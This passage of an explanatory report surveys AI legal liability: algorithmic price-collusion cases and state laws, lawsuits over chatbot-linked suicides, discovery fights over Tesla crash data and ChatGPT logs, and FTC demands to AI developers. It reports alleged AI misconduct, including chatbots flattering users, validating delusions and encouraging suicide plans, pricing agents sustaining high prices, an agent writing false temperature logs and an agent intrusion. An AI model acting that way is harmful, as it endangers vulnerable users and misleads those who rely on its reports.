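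Hotel guests did worse in *Gibson v. Cendyn*, a case over room-pricing software used on the Las Vegas Strip. On appeal, they dropped their claim that the hotels had agreed with one another to use the software, but kept their argument that the hotels' separate licenses with Cendyn had together raised prices. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected that argument in August 2025 because the licenses did not restrict how the hotels competed for guests. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on April 20, 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *High Court Turns Away Price-Fixing Case Against Vegas Hotels* (2026).

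The use of private data helps explain the different outcomes. Morrison Foerster's *Algorithmic Collusion Theories Check Out Time* (2025) notes that courts dismissed several hotel cases in which the plaintiffs had not alleged that the software used competitors' confidential information to make its recommendations.

Yardi, another supplier of rental software, has had mixed results in court. In December 2024 a federal judge in Seattle ruled that renters could pursue a per se claim against the company and its clients, and Glad still cited that ruling in May 2026 as one side of a split among the courts. But in a separate case in 2025, a California state court ruled for Yardi before trial after finding no evidence that its software used one client's confidential data to recommend another client's rents.

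### The California and New York laws of 2025

California's AB 325, in force since January 1, 2026, covers any "common pricing algorithm", meaning a method that two or more people use and that relies on competitors' data to influence a price. It prohibits using or distributing such an algorithm as part of an illegal agreement, and coercing someone to adopt the algorithm's recommended price. A vendor that penalizes clients for rejecting its recommendations could therefore break the law even without proof that the clients agreed with each other.

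AB 325 also makes it easier to start a lawsuit under California antitrust law. The complaint must make an agreement plausible, but no longer has to include facts suggesting that the firms did not act independently. The plaintiff must still prove the agreement later, unless the claim is about coercion.

New York's law applies only to residential rents but goes further. It covers software that collects data such as rents or occupancy from two or more landlords, analyzes it and recommends terms. A landlord who sets rents based on those recommendations, knowingly or with reckless disregard, breaks the law, so a landlord who says the algorithm chose the price comes close to admitting a violation. The law took effect in December 2025, a month after RealPage sued to block it on free speech grounds.

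Neither law does much about separate systems that learn to keep prices high. If two shops use different pricing agents that read each other's public prices, the shops aren't using a common algorithm and haven't coerced anybody.

### Testing for collusion

When competitors use the same pricing software, an auditor can test whether one client's private data affects the price recommended to another. For example, the auditor could change one landlord's confidential rents in a copy of the system, keep everything else fixed, and see whether a competing landlord's recommended rent changes. A court-appointed monitor is better placed to run this test than the software's vendor, which has an interest in a clean result. The test can miss the influence of data used in earlier training, and it can't show whether the landlords knew about the sharing.

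Systems that learn separately are harder to test. In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024), Hartline, Long and Zhang propose a statistical test based on *regret*, the extra profit a seller would have earned by charging other prices while its rivals' prices stayed the same. In the petrol example, a station that never cuts its high price has a regret of €600 a day, because the test ignores the retaliation that made a cut unattractive. A regulator would apply the test to data from the seller's algorithm, and a seller with low regret would pass.

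A badly run business could fail the test without colluding, because it also misses profitable prices. A seller could also pass the test while customers pay far too much. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion without Threats*, prove that near-monopoly prices can arise when one seller uses an algorithm that guarantees low regret, and so could pass, while the other maximizes profit against it.

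Even a fairly accurate test would produce many false alarms if collusion is rare. Suppose a regulator screens 10,000 local markets, of which 200 are collusive. If the test catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, it flags 180 collusive markets and 490 innocent ones. About 27% of the flagged markets would be collusive, so a flag would justify an investigation but not a penalty.

Clark and Ershov suggest that authorities also test algorithms in simulated markets before firms use them, and flag those that retaliate against price cuts in order to keep prices high. Ordinary competitors also match price cuts, so an auditor would have to check whether the algorithm cuts more deeply than its own profit justifies, and whether it returns to the high price once the rival does.

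An auditor would learn little from reading a language model's code, because no line of it contains the pricing strategy. The auditor would have to run the model with the deployer's instructions against realistic opponents. In the GPT-4 experiments, an agent told to protect profitability charged less when its rival had the undercutting reminder than when both had the profitability wording. A company that chose the opponent for its own audit could therefore make its agent look more competitive than it is in the market.

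## Lawsuits over suicides and self-harm linked to chatbots

The developer of a consumer chatbot is usually also its deployer, so if a user dies by suicide and the family sues, its lawyers can't blame a business customer. They point instead to the user's earlier illness, breaches of the terms of use or a lack of help from people nearby. Families say that the developer trained the model to please, or put engagement or a launch date ahead of safety, and some also sue the company's investors. Both sides argue largely from the same conversations. (Anyone in the United States who is having thoughts of suicide can call or text 988.)

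### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app where people talk to fictional characters, many written by other users. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, which makes the app, along with its two founders and Google. She blamed the app's design, which she said passed the characters off as real people and drew her son into a romantic attachment. The founders had worked at Google before starting the company, and Google had rehired them two months before the suit in a licensing deal reported at $2.7 billion.

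Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment protected what its characters said. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case continue, writing that she was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the model's output was speech. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) explains that she also treated the app as a product where the claims targeted its design features, but not where they targeted the ideas in the conversations. The lack of age checks is clearly a design issue. A model's tendency to agree with its user is harder to classify, because it comes from training but shows up only in what the model says.

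Google said it had not designed or managed the app. Conway still allowed claims that Google had supplied a component and assisted the company. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the ruling did not determine why Sewell died.

No court decided the question. In January 2026, Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. Dupré (2026) reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that Character Technologies was bankrupt in October. Bankruptcy normally halts lawsuits against the bankrupt company, so a family suing now has more reason to argue that Google's contribution mattered.

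### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. He had first used ChatGPT for homework and later discussed suicide with it for months. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* quoted their claim that his death was "the predictable result of deliberate design choices". The Los Angeles Times (2025) quoted their allegation that ChatGPT was "cultivating a relationship with Adam" while drawing him away from people who could help.

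They also alleged a motive. The law firm Tyson & Mendes notes that, according to the complaint, OpenAI's valuation rose from $86 billion to $300 billion after the release of GPT-4o, the model Adam used. That is weak evidence of a motive, since investors could have valued the company more highly for many reasons.

OpenAI answered in November 2025 with two arguments. First, it argued that the full chat history shows that Adam's death "was not caused by ChatGPT", as quoted in Stocktwits' *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*. OpenAI said Adam had told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts going back several years before he used it. Second, it argued that any cause lay "in whole or in part" in Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT", as quoted by Futurism. OpenAI would owe nothing if a jury accepted the first argument, but the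 second might only reduce its share of the fault.

OpenAI's terms required users under 18 to have a parent's consent and prohibited them from getting around its safeguards. The company also said Adam had reported asking people around him for help and getting no response. According to Carrier Management (2025), Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, replied that OpenAI "tries to find fault in everyone else" and that Adam had used ChatGPT in the way OpenAI had programmed it to act.

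OpenAI's answer is weakest where it calls Adam's use of ChatGPT "unforeseeable," because a company that builds software to detect messages about self-harm expects some users to write them. According to the complaint, OpenAI's monitoring software had flagged 377 messages in Adam's conversations for self-harm content, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence.

The two sides also count different things in the transcripts. The family alleges that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, about six times as often as Adam did. OpenAI says that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Both figures may be accurate, because a reply that recommends a crisis line may also mention suicide.

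In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI complained that the family had quoted "selective portions" of the chats. It submitted the transcripts to the court under seal, and said in December that the family wanted to keep only some of them sealed.

### The amended complaint

In October 2025, before OpenAI answered the suit, the Raines amended their complaint to allege intentional misconduct, citing changes to OpenAI's rules for its models. In 2022, the rules called for ChatGPT to refuse to discuss self-harm. In May 2024, shortly before GPT-4o's release, OpenAI told the model to stay in such conversations and give users a space to feel heard. In February 2025, it moved suicide from its list of prohibited content to a list of situations that required extra care.

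The family says OpenAI changed the rules to keep people talking. But a clinician might advise against ending a conversation with someone who has just disclosed suicidal thoughts. OpenAI's internal records could show whether it made the change because of clinical advice, to increase engagement, or both.

The family also alleged that Adam went from a few dozen chats a day in January, 1.6% of them with self-harm language, to about 300 a day in April, 17% of them with such language. By those figures, chats with self-harm language rose from less than one a day to about 50. The timing fits the family's theory that the February change made ChatGPT more dangerous, but it fits equally well with a worsening illness that led Adam to use ChatGPT more.

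OpenAI could help separate these explanations by checking other users' conversations. If the chatbot's responses to self-harm messages changed in February, and users similar to Adam then began sending many more such messages, the family's account would be more convincing. If only Adam's conversations changed, the rule change would be a less likely explanation, though it could still have affected him.

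### Evidence that would test each side's account

| Evidence | Result that helps the family | Result that helps OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Full chat logs | ChatGPT discouraged Adam from confiding in others, or suggested ways around its own safeguards | Adam found ways around the safeguards alone and dismissed repeated advice to get help |
| Safety-classifier records | Few users had scores as high as Adam's, so staff could have reviewed them | A great many did, or high scores were often wrong |
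| Launch records | Staff warned of this danger, and executives cut testing to meet a date | Testers looked for the danger and found little |
| Other model versions, given the same messages | A model OpenAI already had in 2024 answered more safely | Earlier models and competitors' models answered in much the same way |
| Medical records and interviews | Adam's suicidal thoughts began or sharply worsened after heavy use | They were as severe before, or worsened after some other event |

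OpenAI holds the evidence in the second and third rows, and only OpenAI can run its retired models. The family holds Adam's account and knows much more than OpenAI about the rest of his life. OpenAI's lawyers have also sought evidence about his life. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that they had asked for a list of everyone who attended his memorial service.

OpenAI's published account of GPT-4o's flattery concerns an update released two weeks after Adam died, not the version he used, so it is less useful here than it seems.

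Comparisons between model versions also need a suitable baseline. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that an updated GPT-5 gave 52% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. A plaintiff can cite this as evidence that a safer design was possible, while OpenAI can answer that it did not yet know how to build one when it released GPT-4o in May 2024. A comparison with GPT-4, which OpenAI already had by then, would be harder to dismiss.

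The Center for Humane Technology's *Litigation Case Study* attributes such harms to products "optimized to harvest user intimacy" and to companies racing for market dominance. The group discloses that it was an expert consultant to the plaintiffs' lawyers when they launched the case, so its explanation is partisan, as OpenAI's is.

### Lawsuits filed since Raine

In November 2025 two legal groups filed seven more suits against OpenAI, four of them over deaths. The plaintiffs alleged that OpenAI knowingly released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic", according to Fortune (2025). Axios' *OpenAI faces seven more suits over safety, mental health* (2025) reports that they also alleged that OpenAI limited safety testing in its hurry. The plaintiffs thus put more of the blame on a business decision than on the model.

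In February 2026, a California judge ordered that 12 suits be coordinated. In the petition attached to San Francisco County Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), plaintiffs' lawyers argued that eight of the cases involved the same product "and even version". That makes it efficient to collect the launch records once for everyone, but it also means these eight cases can't show whether a different version would have done less harm. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a post on a law professors' blog, cautions that the petition is "a partisan presentation". OpenAI supported coordination, while the Raines opposed it. The order paused all the cases until a coordinating judge took over.

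The number of suits has grown quickly. In July, lawyers told the court that about two dozen suits could become 50 or more (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). By December, Judge Ethan Schulman was overseeing 33 coordinated suits (The San Francisco Focal, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, is also a defendant in some of the suits.

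OpenAI argues in these cases that ChatGPT is a service, not a product. If it wins that argument, the families could lose their strict liability claims and would have to prove negligence, which would make the internal launch records even more important.

Some of the newer cases test the user-blaming defenses in different ways:

- The family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026, alleges that ChatGPT became a philosophy mentor to him and romanticized death. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4o from ChatGPT that February, so his last conversations were presumably with a newer model. If the allegations are right, retiring GPT-4o did not solve the problem.
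- A man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT encouraged his manic thinking before a suicide attempt, Carroll (2026), in *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man’s suicide attempt*, reported. He pleads his illness himself, as a reason the chatbot was dangerous to him. Negligence law generally doesn't excuse a defendant because the victim was unusually vulnerable, though a jury may still ask whether the illness alone explains the attempt.
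- Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and himself in August 2025 after ChatGPT allegedly validated his belief that she was spying on him. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* describes separate suits for the two estates. OpenAI cannot easily rely on its terms of use against Adams, who was not the user, but it can still blame her son.

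Families of the victims of a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, have made the most specific allegation about OpenAI's internal decisions. They say public relations officials overrode the safety team's recommendation to report the shooter's account to the authorities. OpenAI disputes this, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). Chat logs can't settle the dispute, because the relevant evidence is what OpenAI's staff wrote to one another.

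A North Carolina couple suing Google allege that the company carelessly put its Gemini chatbot on school-issued laptops, where the chatbot "coached" their 13-year-old daughter's suicide plans, according to Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*. They describe her as "once-healthy", which would counter an argument that she was already ill. Because the school supplied the laptops, Google could also point to the school's settings and supervision, as a developer might point to those of a business customer. The school's administrator logs would show which age restrictions it had turned on.

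### How common such conversations are

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so the estimate amounted to about 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI also estimated that 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent.

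These figures come from OpenAI's own detection software, and the company warned that such rare conversations are hard to measure. When it asked clinicians to judge whether the model's replies in sensitive conversations were acceptable, they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. The estimates also don't show that ChatGPT makes anyone suicidal. About 5% of American adults say in government surveys that they seriously considered suicide in the past year, so any service with hundreds of millions of users will have many who have had such thoughts.

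Danish researchers, including the psychiatrist Søren Østergaard, searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for mentions of chatbots. They found 38 patients whose chatbot use appeared to have had harmful consequences, such as stronger delusions or more suicidal thoughts. That is about 0.07%, but the true share could be much higher, because clinicians record chatbot use only if they ask about it or a patient brings it up. It could also be lower, because patients who got worse while using a chatbot may have done so for other reasons.

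Roy Perlis and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 21,000 American adults and found that daily users of generative AI had roughly 30% higher odds of at least moderate depression. Because the survey was taken at one moment, it can't show whether heavy AI use makes people depressed or depression leads people to use AI heavily.

There is also some evidence that chatbots help users. In a RAND survey of Americans aged 12 to 21, published in November 2025, about 13% had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, and 93% of those said it had helped. In an earlier study of 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika, 30 volunteered that it had stopped them from attempting suicide. These figures probably overstate the benefit, because satisfied users are more likely to stay with an app and answer questions about it, and people who died could not answer. Neither study measured suicide deaths.

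### Why one death is hard to explain

Even a good study of deaths would not settle an individual case. Suppose researchers found that heavy chatbot users died by suicide 1.5 times as often as otherwise similar people. For every 150 deaths among the heavy users, 100 would have been expected anyway and 50 would be extra. If R is the ratio between the two rates, the extra share is:

(R − 1) / R = (1.5 − 1) / 1.5 ≈ 33%

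A civil plaintiff normally has to show that causation is more likely than not, so the 33% figure alone would fall short. The ratio would have to exceed 2 for more than half the deaths to be extra, a threshold some American courts have used in cases about toxic chemicals. But 33% is an average, and it could be much too low for a boy with no earlier suicidal thoughts and much too high for a man who had already survived two attempts.

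A finding that a chatbot had no overall effect on the suicide rate would not clear its developer either. If the chatbot led 40 people to suicide and kept 40 others from it, the rate would be unchanged, but the families of the 40 who died would be right that the chatbot caused those deaths.

A single transcript can mislead because lawyers see the worst ones. Around 9 in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. If ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users died at that rate, there would be about 72,000 suicides among them a year, or nearly 1,400 a week. Some of these people would have discussed their plans with ChatGPT shortly before they died, so lawyers would find some disturbing transcripts whether or not the chatbot had any effect.

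A transcript can still be strong evidence of what the developer's system did. It can show that the chatbot gave dangerous encouragement, or that a user had decided to call a relative and dropped the idea after its reply, but it can't establish what the user would have done after a better reply. Investigators can send the same messages to another model, but the comparison is exact only up to the first reply that differs, because the real user might have responded differently to that reply and investigators can't test this.

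Researchers who study suicide partly fill this gap with a *psychological autopsy*, in which they interview relatives and friends and review medical records to reconstruct a person's state of mind. In a lawsuit, the closest relatives are often the plaintiffs, and everyone interviewed already knows the outcome. An interviewer who had not read the chats could write down when the person's condition seemed to change, and someone else could then compare those dates with the chat log.

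In California, a family must show that the defendant's conduct was a *substantial factor* in the death, though it need not be the only cause. Conduct generally does not meet this test if the person would have died in the same way without it. Courts have also traditionally treated suicide as a superseding cause that ends the defendant's responsibility, but they make exceptions, for example when the defendant caused the mental state that led to it. Prior illness is therefore relevant evidence but does not by itself defeat a claim, because a chatbot can make an existing danger worse.

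State governments can avoid much of the difficulty of proving what caused a death. On October 14, 2026, eight attorneys general sued OpenAI, following a similar suit by Florida in June. They mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims that its products were safe (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). To prove deception, a state needs to compare what OpenAI told parents with what the company's own tests and staff had found, and generally doesn't have to prove why any particular child died.

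## What courts and regulators can force companies to disclose

The families suing OpenAI want records of how it decided to release GPT-4o, which the company has no reason to publish. They can seek those records through *discovery*, the stage of a US lawsuit before trial in which each side can compel the other to hand over evidence. A judge can punish a company that refuses.

### How discovery works

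Suppose the drugmaker whose medicines spoiled sues the warehouse and the developer of the refrigeration agent's model in a US federal court. It could use these tools:

| Tool | What the drugmaker could get | Common obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to preserve evidence | Transcripts, settings and the model version that still exist | Begins only when a company should expect a lawsuit |
| Document requests | Training records, test results and staff messages about false logs | Objections over cost, relevance and trade secrets |
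| Depositions | Sworn answers from engineers, and from a representative whom the company must prepare | Normally one seven-hour day per witness |
| Inspection | Source code, or access to the model | A protective order limits who may look, where and at what |
| Subpoenas to companies outside the case | The cloud host's record of commands | The host may already have deleted it |
| Expert reports | The other side's opinions, the data behind them and the expert's pay | Experts who won't testify can usually keep their work private |

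Transcripts are the most urgent records to request. A developer that routinely deletes them after 30 days usually breaks no rule if it had no reason to expect a lawsuit by then, so the drugmaker should write to every company involved within days of the loss and ask it to keep them.

If a company loses electronic records it should have kept and nobody can replace them, the judge can order steps to repair the harm. But a federal judge can tell jurors to presume the records were unfavorable only if there is a finding that the company meant to deprive the other side of them. Intent is hard to prove when only the company's employees know why a file disappeared.

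Depositions can reveal what a company's postmortem leaves out. OpenAI has not explained why its on-call staff advised against stopping the test that led to the Hugging Face intrusion. In a deposition, those employees would normally have to answer questions about that advice under oath, although legal privilege can protect what they told the company's lawyers.

The protection for experts who don't testify is a particular problem for diagnostic tests. The developer could have one expert rerun the refrigeration case under fifty conditions, then ask a second expert to repeat only the tests with favorable results and testify about them. The second expert must disclose the data they considered, but the drugmaker might never learn about the other tests, so it would need enough access to the model to run its own.

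Companies can also bury useful documents among useless ones. According to Electrek, the judge in a separate lawsuit over a fatal Tesla crash wrote that Tesla's lawyers had produced about 123,000 pages of "virtually useless" documents four days before a hearing on sanctions.

### The missing crash data in Benavides v. Tesla

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system. He bent down to look for a dropped phone and went through an intersection at about 62 mph, according to Insurance Journal (2026). The car hit a parked SUV that Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside. The crash killed Benavides Leon and severely injured Angulo.

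The car's computer had packed its sensor data from the crash into a file that Tesla calls a snapshot. Starting in May 2023, the plaintiffs asked Tesla for the crash data and for a video made from the snapshot showing what the car had detected. Tesla found some logs and footage from the forward camera. But it said a search of its indexes had turned up no snapshot and concluded that the car had never sent one, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025). Two hearings in 2024 did not resolve the matter.

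In August 2024 the plaintiffs obtained the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that Tesla then proposed switching on the Autopilot computer to see what it held. A hacker advising the plaintiffs, known online as greentheonly, objected that starting it could destroy the data. The two sides eventually agreed on terms for access, and he worked from a forensic copy. Within minutes he found the snapshot, marked for deletion, and a confirmation that Tesla had received it moments after the crash.

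The plaintiffs' video showed the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away, or about 1.9 and 1.3 seconds before impact at 62 mph. The plaintiffs also said log data produced late would prove the radar had detected the SUV from more than 350 feet, nearly four seconds away.

With this evidence, the plaintiffs could ask why the car had detected an obstacle but not warned its driver. Tesla's lawyer, Joel Smith, argued that the same video proved McGee would have had time to react if he had been watching the road, and told jurors that Tesla would "never think about hiding" such helpful data. Both sides could be right, since an attentive driver and a timely warning might each have prevented the crash.

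The plaintiffs asked Judge Beth Bloom to punish Tesla by entering judgment against it, or at least treating the alleged defect as proven. She refused in April 2025, finding that Tesla had been negligent but had not withheld or destroyed evidence on purpose. The plaintiffs also had the data three months before trial. She ordered Tesla to pay the lawyers' and experts' fees that its failure had caused. A company that loses track of decisive evidence may therefore risk little more than paying for the search, if the other side finds the evidence in time.

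In August 2025 the jury assigned 33% of the fault to Tesla, which had blamed McGee entirely. Tesla's share of the compensatory damages was $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Those shares imply total compensatory damages of about $129 million, so a change of ten percentage points in Tesla's fault would have changed the compensatory damages it owed by about $12.9 million, while the punitive damages did not depend on the percentage.

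The verdict may partly reflect how Tesla handled the data. A person familiar with the company's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute over the data probably had a "significant impact on the verdict", while Tesla called it an "irrelevant issue" in its post-trial motion. The size of the award is therefore poor evidence of how much Autopilot contributed to the crash.

Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), a case page from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group that supports Tesla, lists the appeal as pending. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida, Alabama and Georgia have also asked the court to reverse the judgment or cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. If the court applied that multiple to Tesla's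 share of the compensatory damages, the total would fall to about $170 million.

Repeating this discovery would be harder with a hosted AI model. The plaintiffs could check Tesla's account because the police had kept the car's computer. When an agent runs on the developer's servers, usually no one else has a copy of the model's full reasoning.

### The fight over ChatGPT logs

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, alleging that the company had trained its models on Times articles without permission and that ChatGPT could reproduce them. OpenAI replied that the Times had used deceptive prompts to get those results. The two sides dispute the cause of the copying, which may be the model's normal behavior or the way one user prompted it.

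In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all ChatGPT logs indefinitely, including chats users had deleted. District Judge Sidney Stein rejected OpenAI's privacy objections, pointing out that its user agreement allowed it to keep data for legal proceedings, according to *NYT to start searching deleted ChatGPT logs after beating OpenAI in court*. The order did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or business customers with zero-retention agreements. OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended that September, but it still had to keep what it had already saved.

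The parties then disputed which logs the plaintiffs could see. OpenAI had drawn a random sample of 20 million conversations from December 2022 to November 2024, excluding business and API customers, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). OpenAI proposed to search the sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' work. Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million with identifying details removed. She considered them relevant both to the copying and to OpenAI's claim that the Times had manipulated evidence, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI ordered to turn over 20 million ChatGPT chats*.

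The complete sample of 20 million conversations is much better evidence than the search results would have been, because the plaintiffs can check whether the search missed anything and estimate how often ordinary users get copied text. A behavior that occurs in one conversation in a million would appear about 20 times. Plaintiffs suing over a dishonest agent would need a similar sample to show how often it lies.

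OpenAI objected that most of these conversations were irrelevant to the case and belonged to people who were not part of it. Wang answered that removing identifying details and restricting access under a protective order were enough protection, and Stein affirmed Wang's orders on January 5, 2026, as the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reported. The objection has some merit, because the text of a conversation can still identify people after a company removes their names. But OpenAI's alternative would have let the company choose which conversations its opponents saw.

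In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce parts of its president's journal and another 88 million output logs from before it installed a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Those logs are especially useful for diagnosis because a filter can hide what a model would otherwise do.

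### Testing a model under court order

Logs can record what a model did, but finding out why often requires running it again. Federal rules let a party ask to "inspect, copy, test, or sample" an opponent's electronic information, which arguably includes a model. Courts have also made software makers disclose their source code in high-stakes cases. In 2021 a New Jersey appeals court ruled that a murder defendant was entitled to examine the source code of TrueAllele, a program that had linked him to DNA evidence.

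In a typical source-code inspection, an outside expert reads the code on a computer with no internet connection and may print only a few pages. To inspect a language model, the expert has to send it thousands of prompts on the developer's hardware, and a developer that logs them could learn the other side's strategy. In 2024 the Times and OpenAI argued over how many queries the newspaper's experts could run on OpenAI's models and who would pay for them.

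That testing concerned copied text. It is unclear whether any court has ordered a developer to let opponents rerun an agent's misconduct with one condition changed, partly because judges can seal discovery orders and companies can agree on access privately. A useful order would specify the exact model version, require the original system instructions and tools, set the number of reruns each side gets, and require both sides to disclose every result.

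### How US evidence rules treat machine output

Before an expert can testify in federal court, the judge must check that the expert's methods, including any use of AI, are reliable. But a party might instead offer AI output through a witness who only ran the program, and existing rules don't clearly require the same scrutiny in that case. A judicial committee therefore drafted Rule 707, which would require it.

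Under the revised draft in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), a party offering AI output would have to give notice and would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the AI had reliably produced it. Judges would consider whether anyone independent of the developer had evaluated the system, whether the opponent had access to it, and whether anyone could reproduce the output. Because nobody can cross-examine a machine, the committee's explanatory note also suggests warning jurors that machine output can be wrong.

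The draft probably wouldn't cover the refrigeration agent's false temperature log, because the drugmaker would offer it as the misconduct itself, not as an accurate reading. The draft would matter more if a company had another AI model grade a hundred reruns for deception and offered the scores without an expert witness. An agent's confession is harder to classify, but if a party offered one as a reliable explanation of the agent's behavior, the judge would have good reason to ask for evidence that such explanations are accurate.

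The committee decided in May 2026 not to advance the draft yet. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) says any version is more than three years away, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* says officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project.

### The FTC's demands to OpenAI and Anthropic

A regulator can demand records without waiting for a victim to sue. On October 14, 2026, the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic *civil investigative demands*, a kind of subpoena that it can use before deciding whether to bring a case. Each was more than 50 pages long and covered documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). The agency also planned to send demands to outside AI organizations. Twelve days later, it demanded testimony from Anthropic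 executives, according to Curi's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

If a company refuses an FTC demand for records, the agency has to ask a federal court to enforce it. The FTC is investigating possible consumer protection violations, so it may never need to determine why an AI agent broke into another company's systems. The same applies to the states suing OpenAI for deception. The FTC also generally keeps the records it obtains confidential, so the public could see little of the evidence if the case settles.

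The demands cover internal incident records that outsiders have not seen. These records may contradict Ferguson's view that supposedly rogue systems were only following instructions.

Congressional committees can also issue subpoenas. They need a legislative purpose but not a suspected violation, so they could ask about causes more directly. It is unclear whether any committee has subpoenaed a developer over the 2026 agent incidents.

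### Whether lawsuits are a good way to find causes

Lawsuits are good at exposing false or mistaken company accounts. Tesla searched for the snapshot and concluded that it never arrived, but its opponents had the money, legal powers and motive to keep looking. After finding contradictory evidence, Tesla also withdrew a service technician's testimony that he had never powered on the Autopilot computer. A company investigating itself may have less reason to keep checking an answer that suits it.

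But lawsuits are slow. More than six years passed between the Key Largo crash and the verdict. A developer may replace its model many times in that period, so a trial could reveal the cause of a failure too late to protect the model's users.

Most cases also end before anyone decides what happened. Tesla had settled at least four similar cases before trial, and it turned down a $60 million settlement in this one, according to Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025). If it had accepted, no jury would have divided the fault, and much of the evidence might have stayed confidential. Even Bloom's order on the missing data was originally under seal.

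When a case does reach a verdict, the jury answers legal questions that may not match the technical ones. The plaintiffs argued both that the car failed to alert McGee and that Tesla should not have let Autopilot operate on that kind of road. The finding that Tesla was 33% at fault doesn't show how much each alleged failure contributed or which part of the software engineers should change. A verdict holding an AI developer partly responsible could be just as uninformative if jurors didn't say whether the problem was in its training, warnings or testing.

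Each side also hires its own experts, and the experiment with forensic psychologists suggests that their judgments may favor the side paying them. Federal judges can appoint a neutral expert, though they rarely do. In an AI case, that expert could choose which reruns to do before either company had seen any results.

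## Driver, manufacturer and automation in crash and accident investigations

Lawsuits determine who pays for an accident, but most countries also have an agency, such as the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) in the United States, that investigates transport accidents only to prevent future ones. These agencies have long investigated accidents in which an operator, an automated system and its manufacturer could each be at fault. Their findings have often differed from the first explanations, and the agencies have sometimes disagreed with one another.

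### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, Lion Air flight 610 off Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. All 346 people on board died. In both cases a faulty sensor overstated the angle at which the wings met the oncoming air. A flight-control program called MCAS, which relied on that one sensor, reacted as if the plane were close to stalling and repeatedly pushed the nose down.

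Boeing first drew attention to pilots and mechanics. About a week after the Lion Air crash, it reminded airlines of an existing procedure for stopping unwanted movements of the stabilizer, the part of the tail that MCAS controls. After Indonesia's preliminary report that November, Boeing pointed out that another crew had used the procedure on the plane's previous flight and landed safely. But MCAS was "largely unknown" before the accident, according to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*, so pilots could not have known what was moving the stabilizer.

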